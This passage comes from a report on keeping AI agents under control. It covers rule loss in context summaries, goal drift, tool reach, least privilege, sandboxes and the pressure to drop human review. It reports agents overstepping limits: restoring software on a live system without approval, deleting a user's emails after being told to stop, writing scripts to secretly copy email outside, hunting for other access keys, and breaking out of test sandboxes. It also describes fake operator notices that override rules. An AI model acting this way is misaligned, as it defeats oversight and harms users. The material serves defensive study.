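They also tested whether compaction alone does harm. In the four areas chosen for this comparison, agents never lost control when the summary kept the limits, but did so in 87 per cent of runs when it omitted them. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of some software, but needed the release owner's permission to carry this out. The summary without this restriction described an available way to restore the old version directly, and the agent used it on the live system.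 When the summary included the restriction, the same model asked the release owner.

The researchers deliberately left the limits out of these summaries, so the 55, 62 and 87 per cent figures show what can happen when limits are lost, not how often they are lost. The agent could no longer read the rule, so from its point of view it wasn't disobeying anything. It still sounded confident and on task in its status messages, and asking it about its intentions probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

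Agents on long tasks can also break rules they have not lost. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in view. The researchers suggest that breaking a rule might even cause its loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

### Re-inserting the rules

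If compaction removes a rule, the harness can put it back. Chen's method, constraint pinning, stores the rules separately, leaves them out of compaction and adds them word for word to each new context. This reduced violations to 0 per cent for all seven models. The rules took up about 47 of the thousands of tokens in a long task. Pinning also didn't make agents refuse legitimate work. In a separate test, they completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was just part of the conversation.

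Someone or something still has to identify the limits. Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads only the user's messages and adds any limits to a list, which the harness attaches to each summary. With this list, over 90 per cent of limits survived. Agents chose the permitted option in 93 to 96 per cent of test questions, up from about 54 per cent, which was little better than guessing because the questions had only two options.

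A firm can get much of the same benefit by putting a rule in the system message, provided its harness preserves this message during compaction. Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there. In *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, the software developer Law Zava (2026) recommends a broader precaution, which is to treat the first turn after compaction as a new session for permissions. The harness then reloads the task and its scope before the agent may use any tool. A firm can also force a reset in a test environment and see what the agent does next.

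Another option is to shorten the context without rewriting it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising, and suggests that agents lose limits because of rewriting, not shortening. In Chen's results, however, simply cutting the oldest messages caused violations in 38 per cent of cases, more than summarising did, while a method that kept the oldest message caused none. Limits seem to survive when the harness keeps the user's own instructions, however it saves space elsewhere. Old tool results are usually much safer to remove than those instructions.

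Re-inserting rules works only for rules that someone has stated clearly enough to copy, and it doesn't force the agent to obey them. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's rule after compaction in the inbox experiment, sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13. The summary was the same in both cases, and it had sometimes turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails. A correct rule may be less effective when the summary misstates the goal.

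False updates are another weakness. When Chen added a fake operator notice that new rules had replaced the pinned ones, violations rose from 0 to 17 per cent. Labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override reduced this only to 10 per cent. A model that receives both the rules and the supposed update as text can't reliably tell whether the update is real.

The method also doesn't help if the agent abandons a goal that is still in its context. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) reports a case from OpenAI. In October 2026, an internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness priorities when the harness compacted its context. The summary correctly described the task, but the agent started looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt the environment,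 and it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an outside address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case.

This happened to an experimental model during training, not to a product, and one incident doesn't show how common such failures are. But the model was more recent than those in the drift experiments, and its goal changed suddenly. Repeating the task in the context might not have prevented this, because the task was already there.

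Some drift may therefore need an outside check. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift often builds up through actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. It proposes training a second agent to notice and correct drift during the task. For the storage firm, a simple version could compare the bill with the target every day. That would catch an agent buying faster storage, but not one reducing the bill by deleting files under legal hold. The most reliable protection for those files is still a block that software enforces outside the model.

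### Whether a steady agent will accept correction

Menon and colleagues think present agents pose less risk of deception and manipulation because they can't pursue a goal steadily over a long task. A steadier agent wouldn't have this limitation, and they are concerned that it might also lack corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction from people.

The concern is reasonable for an agent with a hidden goal, since a long deception requires consistency. But drift is a poor safeguard against deception. It can weaken good goals as well as bad ones, so an agent that can't keep to a harmful plan may not keep to the legal-hold rule either. A drifting agent also won't necessarily accept correction. It may give in to a stream of investor emails and still ignore its owner.

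In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, an agent pursued profit for 15 rounds, then the researchers edited its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately, and so did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most runs. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

In these tests, an agent could resist pressure to drift and still accept a new goal. GPT-5.1 did both, and it also recovered from another agent's drift. Qwen3 adopted GPT-4o mini's drift and failed to follow the change in its instructions. Copying past behaviour could explain both failures. If so, an agent that gives its current instructions more weight than its history should drift less and follow new instructions more reliably.

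This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers edited the instructions without announcing the change, so an agent that kept the old goal may not have noticed it. They didn't test an agent that understood the change and had a reason to oppose it, which is the case that makes corrigibility difficult. All these models also have newer versions, which may be steadier.

Another of their tests shows why sticking to a goal isn't good or bad in itself. The standing instructions set profit as the goal, and a user then asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the standing instructions in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. GPT-5.1 was right if the user had no authority to change the goal, but if the user was the manager who set the task and had changed her mind, it ignored a legitimate correction. Whether the agent is under control therefore depends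 on who is allowed to change the goal.

Chen's false operator message illustrates that an agent that accepts every apparent correction is easy for an impostor to redirect, as well as for its owner. Chen concludes that protecting against impostors requires a trusted channel outside the text that the model reads. The storage firm could let only a signed-in manager change the goal and limits, through a settings page that the agent can't edit. The harness would then replace the pinned text, so the agent would never have to judge whether a message in a folder or an email came from her.

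People should be able to stop an agent without relying on its judgement. Yue told OpenClaw to stop deleting her emails, but it continued. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. A stop button that ends the loop in the harness would have worked whether the agent had forgotten her rule, drifted from her goal or understood her and carried on anyway.

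## Limiting the tools an agent can use or acquire

A limit on tools works even when nobody is watching, unlike a stop button, which someone must press in time. In Tencent's simulations, no agent lost control without a tool for the forbidden action. The control argument's fourth premise is that an agent gains new abilities only when a human decides it should. If the storage agent has no way to delete files, and only a person can change that, the backups are safe from deletion even when the reviewer is tired and the legal-hold rule is no longer in the context.

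### Four ways an agent gains abilities

A firm might try to make the fourth premise true by banning new tools, but an agent can still gain abilities by finding them, writing them or combining the ones it has.

| How the ability arises | In the storage example | Does a ban on new tools cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person gives it | An employee adds a deletion tool | Yes |
| The agent finds it | The agent connects to a service that offers a deletion tool, or comes across an administrator's password | Only in part: the harness can refuse an unapproved tool, but a password is not a tool |
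| The agent writes it | The agent writes a script that deletes files and runs it from the command line | Usually not, because the harness registers only another use of the command line |
| The agent combines what it has | The agent reads a contract and emails the text to an outsider | No, because the firm had approved both tools |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, has made it easy for agents to find tools. A program called an MCP server offers tools to any agent that supports the standard. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) explains that an agent can discover a server's tools while it works. An employee who approves a server rather than a fixed list of its tools may therefore also be approving any tools its maker adds later.

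An agent can also extend its abilities without finding a new tool. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, searched settings and configuration files for other access keys. With such a key, it could have used its existing tools on systems that nobody had given it access to.

### The reach of a tool set

To know what an agent could do, a firm needs to look at the reach of the agent's tools, meaning all the effects that any sequence of calls to them could produce. The reach of a set of tools *T*, written *R*(*T*), depends on the permissions and keys the tools use as well as on the tools themselves.

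Suppose one agent can read the firm's contracts but can't send anything. It can't disclose a contract to an outsider. Another agent can send email but can't read the contracts, so it can't disclose one either. An agent with both tools can. For two tool sets *A* and *B*,

*R*(*A* ∪ *B*) ⊇ *R*(*A*) ∪ *R*(*B*)

where ∪ means "combined with" and ⊇ means "contains". The left side can be larger than the right, and here the extra effect is the disclosure.

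*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a procedure for calculating what a set of abilities can lead to. Someone first writes rules stating which abilities together produce another. The procedure starts with the abilities the agent has, adds the result of every rule whose required abilities are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. Under the rule {read contracts, send email} → {disclose contracts}, an agent with both abilities gains the ability to disclose contracts in the first round, while an agent with only one of them gains nothing.

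Spera uses an example of this kind to prove that two agents may together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. The example needs only three abilities and one joint rule. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but the methods for checking them are newer. The calculation is fast, but a dangerous set of abilities will look safe if nobody thought to write down the relevant rule. Of 900 recorded runs from public tests of tool use, 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed several earlier results at once. Most of these steps were presumably harmless, like booking a flight, which requires both a price and a visa check. The figure suggests that a firm that checks its tools one at a time, or even in simple chains, will often miss how they work together. Spera has a provisional patent on the method and so stands to benefit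 if the problem is considered important.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how restricted it is, because a command line allows far more than most tools do. With one, an agent can read, change and delete files, install software and run programs it has written, within the limits of its account and network connection. An agent whose only tool is a command line might be able to erase a whole archive of bills, while an agent with thirty tools that each read one kind of bill can't change anything.

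An approved list does not solve this problem if it includes a general-purpose tool. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* proves this for an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever program it receives as input. An agent can call only approved tools and still run a dangerous program by passing it to the interpreter as data. The proof uses a hypothetical agent that first runs some other program and passes on the dangerous one only if the first finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether such an agent is dangerous could also predict whether any given program will finish, which no algorithm can do in general. If memory and running time have fixed limits, prediction is possible in principle but can take too long to be useful.

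This result shows that no filter can block every dangerous program while allowing every harmless one. A filter that also blocks many harmless programs could still be safe. More importantly, the storage firm doesn't need to predict which program will run if no program can access the backups. The proof is therefore a good reason to restrict what a command line can affect and to expect less from software that tries to recognise bad commands.

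### The supply of tools, including tools that agents write

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public agent tools by tracking MCP servers up to February 2026, up from about 4,900 in January 2025. Over the 16 months of the study, tools that change something, such as those that edit files or send email, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads.

The download figures also show why counting tools is misleading. General-purpose tools, such as those that can control a web browser or run any code, made up 14 per cent of the tools but 45 per cent of downloads. Narrower tools are also becoming more consequential. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads measure installations rather than how often agents call the tools, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures. The data also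 exclude private tools, so they are a better guide to the direction of change than to what agents do in a typical firm.

Installing a tool can give it more access than the user realises. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes the MCP specification's warning that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". An MCP server on the user's computer runs with the user's permissions, so a tool that only needs to read a calendar may be able to open everything else the user can. Surapani and colleagues cite research finding that MCP servers frequently have broad access to the machine they run on.

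Agents increasingly help to write these tools. Among new MCP servers, the share with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because Stein's method detects only labelled contributions. In most cases a person presumably wanted the tool and asked an agent to code it, rather than the agent deciding during a task that it needed a new ability. Stein treats tools that an agent both conceives and creates as a possible future development. If that became common, agents could produce tools faster than people could oversee them, and counting public tools would no longer reveal much.

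These figures measure how often AI helps to write tools, not how much better agents perform with them. The tools probably save time. If the storage agent writes a script that matches backups to departments, it can reuse the script next month. Agents can also install or save "skills", which are reusable workflows for a particular kind of task. But *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that skills, like tools, can each be safe alone and still be unsafe together.

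Whether a self-written tool threatens the fourth premise depends on whose permissions it uses. A script that makes only calls the agent could already make does not extend the agent's reach. The agent's reach grows if the script later runs with greater permissions, for example because an administrator starts using it. The storage firm could therefore let its agent write scripts freely, as long as they run only with the agent's permissions until a person has reviewed them.

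A script can weaken human approval even when it doesn't expand what the agent can affect. An agent that deletes one file per call needs 4,000 calls to delete 4,000 files, so a reviewer has many chances to object. A script can delete them all in one call, which gives the reviewer only one chance.

### Least privilege and temporary permissions

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its present task needs. Under this rule, the storage agent could read bills and list files throughout the task, but could move files only out of the backup folder. It could delete only the files on a list that a manager had approved. Limits on a tool's inputs matter as much as the choice of tools here, because an agent with a general delete permission could remove far more than one restricted to 40 specific files.

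Permissions can also be limited in time. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as authority it holds, and argues for granting high-risk authority only when the task requires it. Suppose the storage agent works for 30 days and needs 15 minutes to delete the approved files. A permission that lasts all month is open 2,880 times as long as necessary. Closing it after 15 minutes leaves much less time for a planted instruction or a bad summary to cause a deletion, though it doesn't prevent a mistake within those 15 minutes.

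Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases. It proposes that the part of the agent that plans should count each extra permission against a plan, along with any permission it holds but no longer uses. The agent could also hand permissions back, and software outside the planner would make sure they were revoked.

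*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates two other remedies. The first instructs the agent to prefer tools with few privileges and to retry at the same level before moving up. The second trains it to move up only as a last resort. Both aim to improve the agent's choice of tool, but they still leave that choice to the agent. If the storage firm never supplies a tool that can delete the whole archive, it doesn't need to worry about how often the agent would pick that tool.

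Least privilege is hard to apply because the firm has to predict which permissions a task will need. An agent with too few gets stuck, for example because it can't compress a folder without permission to write there, while unneeded permissions leave more room for mistakes and attacks. Some needs become clear only during the task, so a workable system needs a way to add permissions without letting the agent grant them to itself.

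### Limits that the harness or a sandbox enforces

Suppose the harness has a rule to refuse the deletion of any file with the label "legal hold", and compaction has removed the same rule from the agent's context:

1. The model, unaware of any restriction, requests the deletion of a contract.
2. The harness looks up the file's label in the storage service.
3. It finds "legal hold", refuses the call and returns an error.

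Neither the second nor the third step depends on the agent's context, so the result would be the same whether the model had retained the rule, lost it or reasoned its way to an exception. For this reason, *Bounded Agents* does not count an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" as equivalent to an approval gate in software outside the model.

The harness applies the rule exactly as someone wrote it. If nobody labelled the contract, the harness deletes it, although a model that had read about the court case might have hesitated. The agent must also be unable to change the rule, because an agent that can edit its own permission file can remove its limits. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes modifying an agent's configuration.

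Rules about names and inputs work well for narrow tools but poorly for a command line, because the harness would have to work out what each command does. A sandbox avoids this problem by limiting the agent's programs to certain folders and network addresses, so the harness doesn't need to interpret commands. If the storage agent's command line runs in a sandbox that holds copies of the bills and has no connection to the archive, no script the agent writes there can delete a backup.

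That protection takes work to maintain. According to Anthropic, someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The storage agent eventually has to move real backups, so the firm could keep the command line inside the sandbox and add one tool outside it that only moves named files to the archive. The agent could then analyse the files in any way, but it could affect the real ones only by archiving them.

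### Told and enforced boundaries in the 2026 test incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions in all four tests said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so no technical barrier enforced that limit. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

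The false sentence may have made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. For much the same reason, Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong signs that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs, its behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that targeting it was permitted.

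A model can therefore misjudge both whether a boundary applies and what it covers. A second model that checks actions can also make errors. Anthropic later tested how Claude Code's auto mode would have responded in three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of an internal research model's. Closing the network connection would have stopped all three models from reaching the internet, regardless of their own or a reviewing model's judgement.

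Anthropic also gave its models simulated coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing the edge of their sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The exact rates depend on the simulation's setup, but the newest models clearly did much better. A firm that relies on telling its agent where to stop would have to repeat this measurement for every new model. Serious cases seem to be rare, since Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. But models may have had both an open connection and a reason to use it in very few of those runs.

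Enforced boundaries can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A firm should therefore test a sandbox before relying on it, for instance by trying to connect to the outside from within it. Such a test would probably have exposed the mistake behind Anthropic's four incidents before any model started work.

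Another case is more troubling for the control argument. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. People had deliberately given the model internet access, so the fourth premise was true, at least for the connection, and the agent still overstepped. Controlling who grants an ability doesn't control how the agent uses it, so the grant has to be narrow.

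### Progent and permissions that grow only with approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that grants an agent narrow permissions and changes them as a task develops. The system sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call against a list of rules about tool names and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as new information arrives, but ordinary software decides whether to allow each call.

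In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read email, look up the account and post to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
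3. The agent learns the account name. The model proposes that Slack messages may go only to that account. This removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the proposal again needs approval, and without it the software blocks the call.

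Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow. The system applies a change from *P* to *P′* automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Software that solves logical formulas checks this condition, so persuasive text can't affect the answer. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink. This is close to the fourth premise if a human gives the approvals.

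Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks in which attackers had planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the first and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on the second. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the main model they tested, the agent completed about as many tasks as before, and with other models it completed at most slightly fewer. A simpler defence that removed whole tools, without considering their inputs, stopped fewer attacks and caused a larger drop in completed tasks.

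In these main tests, the system approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore came much more from the rules the model wrote than from the guarantee about approval. The first set of rules alone, written before the agent had read anything an attacker could influence, reduced successful attacks from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent. With human approval, the rate on the first collection fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts would probably have done worse. But only 6 per cent of the rule changes needed approval, so a reviewer would have far fewer requests to get tired of.

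*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised Progent because its guarantees depend on correct rules and planted text might lead an update to loosen them. The check on expansions in the version published in May 2026 answers the second criticism if someone reviews the expansions, but it can't fix a rule that was too broad from the start. Progent also doesn't protect against an attack that stays within the task's legitimate permissions, such as text on a web page that leads a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another.

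Progent's rules apply to one call at a time, so they may allow actions that are safe separately but harmful together. If a task requires both reading contracts and sending email, the rules may allow both, and the agent could email a contract to an outsider. *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) describes a system that also records what the agent has already done. An administrator lists combinations of actions that must not occur in the same session, and software outside the model blocks any call that would complete one. For example, an agent that was allowed to email outsiders can lose that permission once it reads a confidential document.

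The tests simulated the worst case, in which the model already complies with the attacker, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Without the system, attempts to send data to an outsider succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the type of work. With it, none did. A further check, on whether an action fits the declared task, reduced destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent and manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. The guarantee about combinations covers only those on the list, so it has the same weakness as Spera's rules.

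This protection reduced task completion more than Progent did, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Some loss is hard to avoid when rules restrict types of action, because honest work often needs the same combination of actions as theft. The storage agent, for example, has to read file lists and email departments about them, so a ban on emailing after reading would stop its work. The firm could apply the ban only to outside addresses and have an employee send the occasional message to an auditor.

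## Pressure to give agents more tools and more freedom

Every restriction on the storage agent takes up some of the firm's time or money, so someone there will eventually propose removing one. The fifth premise of the control argument is that the goals, approvals and limits stay in place despite this pressure. Much of the pressure comes from people who want the work done faster. Agents might add to it if they tend to seek more permissions than they were given.

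### The economic case for agents

In Karnofsky's "tool mode", software recommends actions and a person carries them out. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't be content with advice, because agents have two advantages. The first is economic. A driver would rather be at the destination than have good directions, and the storage firm would rather have a lower bill than a list of files to delete.

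Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the work down. Branwen bases this point on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. Suppose a job takes the storage agent 200 actions at 3 seconds each, and a manager spends 20 seconds reviewing each action. The actions take 10 minutes and the reviews take about 67, so a faster agent could save at most 10 minutes.

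| Arrangement | Agent's time | Review time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager reviews every action | 600 s | 4,000 s | 4,600 s |
| The same, with an infinitely fast agent | 0 s | 4,000 s | 4,000 s |
| Nobody reviews anything | 600 s | 0 s | 600 s |
| Manager reviews ten of the 200 actions | 600 s | 200 s | 800 s |

Removing review makes the job 7.7 times faster, whereas even an infinitely fast agent would save only 13 per cent of the time if review stayed. The speedup from removing review grows as agents get faster. If each action took 1 second, the job would take 4,200 seconds with review and 200 without it, which is 21 times faster.

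The firm can get most of this gain while keeping some review. If the manager checks only the ten actions that could do serious damage, the job is still 5.75 times faster than with full review, and dropping those last ten prompts would save just over three minutes. Delay is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring approval for every action than against requiring it for a few dangerous ones. These figures hold only if she answers immediately, and a single prompt that arrives during her lunch break could delay the agent for an hour.

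Branwen adds that people may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves, and later chose among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which an automated check caught many more of the dangerous commands than people did, suggests that human reviewers could also come to make results worse. However, a firm that removes its reviewer may not learn for years whether she was preventing anything, while a chess team knows within hours whether it has lost.

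Companies that build AI face the same incentives as companies that use it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the development of agents to user demand and investor enthusiasm. It quotes a January 2025 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year.

### Whether acting also makes an AI more intelligent

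Branwen's second argument is that agents will be better at thinking as well as at getting things done, because they can choose what to look at, which experiment to run and how long to work on a hard part of the problem. For example, a model that receives a fixed list of backups has to guess which ones hold unique records, while an agent can open a doubtful folder, look for a second copy and try restoring a file. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can match any advisory tool, because it can always choose to only advise, and that it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

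The proof is about performance. An agent that can do everything an advisory tool can may also delete something the tool could not. In the storage job, the actions that improve the agent's understanding are mostly reading files and running tests on copies. Karnofsky had already allowed his tool a small set of safe actions for gathering data. The second argument is therefore a much better reason to let an agent investigate freely than to let it delete files.

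Agents and advisory systems could also specialise instead of competing. Nearly all the computation used to train models such as GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict a fixed body of text, and comparatively light further training turned them into chatbots. If most of a model's intelligence comes from this kind of prediction, large models that never act could continue to do most of the work, with agents adding only a little. This argument is probably weaker now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning. It also offers little reassurance about control, because a harness can give tools to a model however the model became intelligent.

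### What pushes the other way

Branwen concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing in the same way may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. The risk of a rare disaster can justify keeping human review, as a rough calculation shows. Reviewing all 200 actions takes the manager 67 minutes, which costs the firm $67 if her time is worth $60 an hour. If dropping the review adds a one-in-1,000 chance of losing records worth $100,000, the expected loss is $100. The firm should then keep the review, unless finishing an hour earlier is worth more than the $33 difference.

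That result depends on who pays for the loss. If the lost records mainly hurt the customers, and they can't sue, the firm saves $67 and bears almost none of the $100. Liability would make the firm count the customers' loss as its own. A legal duty to keep a human reviewer, by contrast, applies even when a firm underestimates the risk, but the firm may satisfy it with a reviewer who approves everything.

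Competition can weaken these restraints. A firm that skips review finishes sooner than its rivals every day, while a disaster that would show why review matters may not happen for ten years. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where software buys and sells within fractions of a second. Trading firms could not stay profitable if they kept many people in the loop, so when their software goes wrong, people may struggle to find the problem before losses mount.

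### How users loosen approval

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but many users chose to reduce the number of prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 per cent had written their own rule allowing certain commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

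Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which has essentially the same effect because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had let the agent do almost anything from the command line without approval. Many of them may have thought they were making a small exception for a familiar tool.

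The 25 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Some of those sessions may have run inside a sandbox, where skipping prompts can be sensible, and a share of sessions gives heavy users more weight than a share of users would. Still, a quarter of sessions is too many to attribute to a few reckless users.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and stopped charging those users for the extra computation the check requires. In late October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. At team and enterprise customers that had adopted automatic approval, people who used it completed about 25 per cent more code changes than those who did not. They may already have been more productive, but a manager comparing two teams would see the difference whatever its cause.

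The software company Gusto adopted automatic approval because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks entirely, so the change probably strengthened oversight there. Concern about serious errors also affected the design. Anthropic initially made the setting optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review it, and the check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

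### Autonomy and experience

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how people supervise agents as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by about 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 per cent. The longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier, although the typical stretch remained around 45 seconds.

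The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models don't fully explain it, and that users were also coming to trust the agent or giving it more ambitious tasks. On this reading, people were giving the agent freedom that its abilities already supported. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

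Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic therefore argues that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also warns governments against requiring approval of every action, arguing that this would slow work without necessarily making it safer.

This argument has some merit, but the reasons for the interruptions make it less reassuring. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Users also interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. None of the five reasons listed clearly concerned a dangerous action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And an interruption can't undo an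 action that has already run, which is serious if the action deleted a backup.

People also supervised agents less on more complicated work. In traffic from Anthropic's business customers, a human was involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, which supports the idea that firms could review just those. A Claude model made these classifications from limited context and tended to overestimate human involvement.

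### Review under a target to double output

Oversight can weaken without a firm deciding to weaken it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by accepted code changes per engineer per month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

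The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers proposed an average of 44.3 changes each in April 2026, up from a monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Because the number of developers had also grown, total changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
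|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes in total, but the number of changes grew faster. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On these figures, the number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment.

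He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. These measures would miss undiscovered security flaws and code that will be expensive to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and placed no limit on spending, so the results may not be typical.

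The choice of target matters most for the fifth premise. The company counted accepted changes, so its measure of success recorded the extra output but not the loss of human review. The storage firm would create the same problem if it rewarded its manager only for the size of the bill. She would then have a reason to read the deletion requests less carefully, even if nobody told her to.

Public software projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Changes with detectable AI help were typically less likely than other changes to get a human review,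 with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. For people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The organisations include prominent AI developers, which presumably know the risks of agents better than most firms.

### Instrumental goals

The pressure so far has come from people, but it could also come from agents if they tend to seek more power whatever their task. An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing because it helps achieve something else, and making money is the standard example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals are "convergent", meaning that they would help with a very wide range of final goals. For the storage agent, these might include gaining wider permissions, getting more computing power and not being switched off before the bill reaches $40,000. The agent could pursue all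 of these without valuing power for its own sake.

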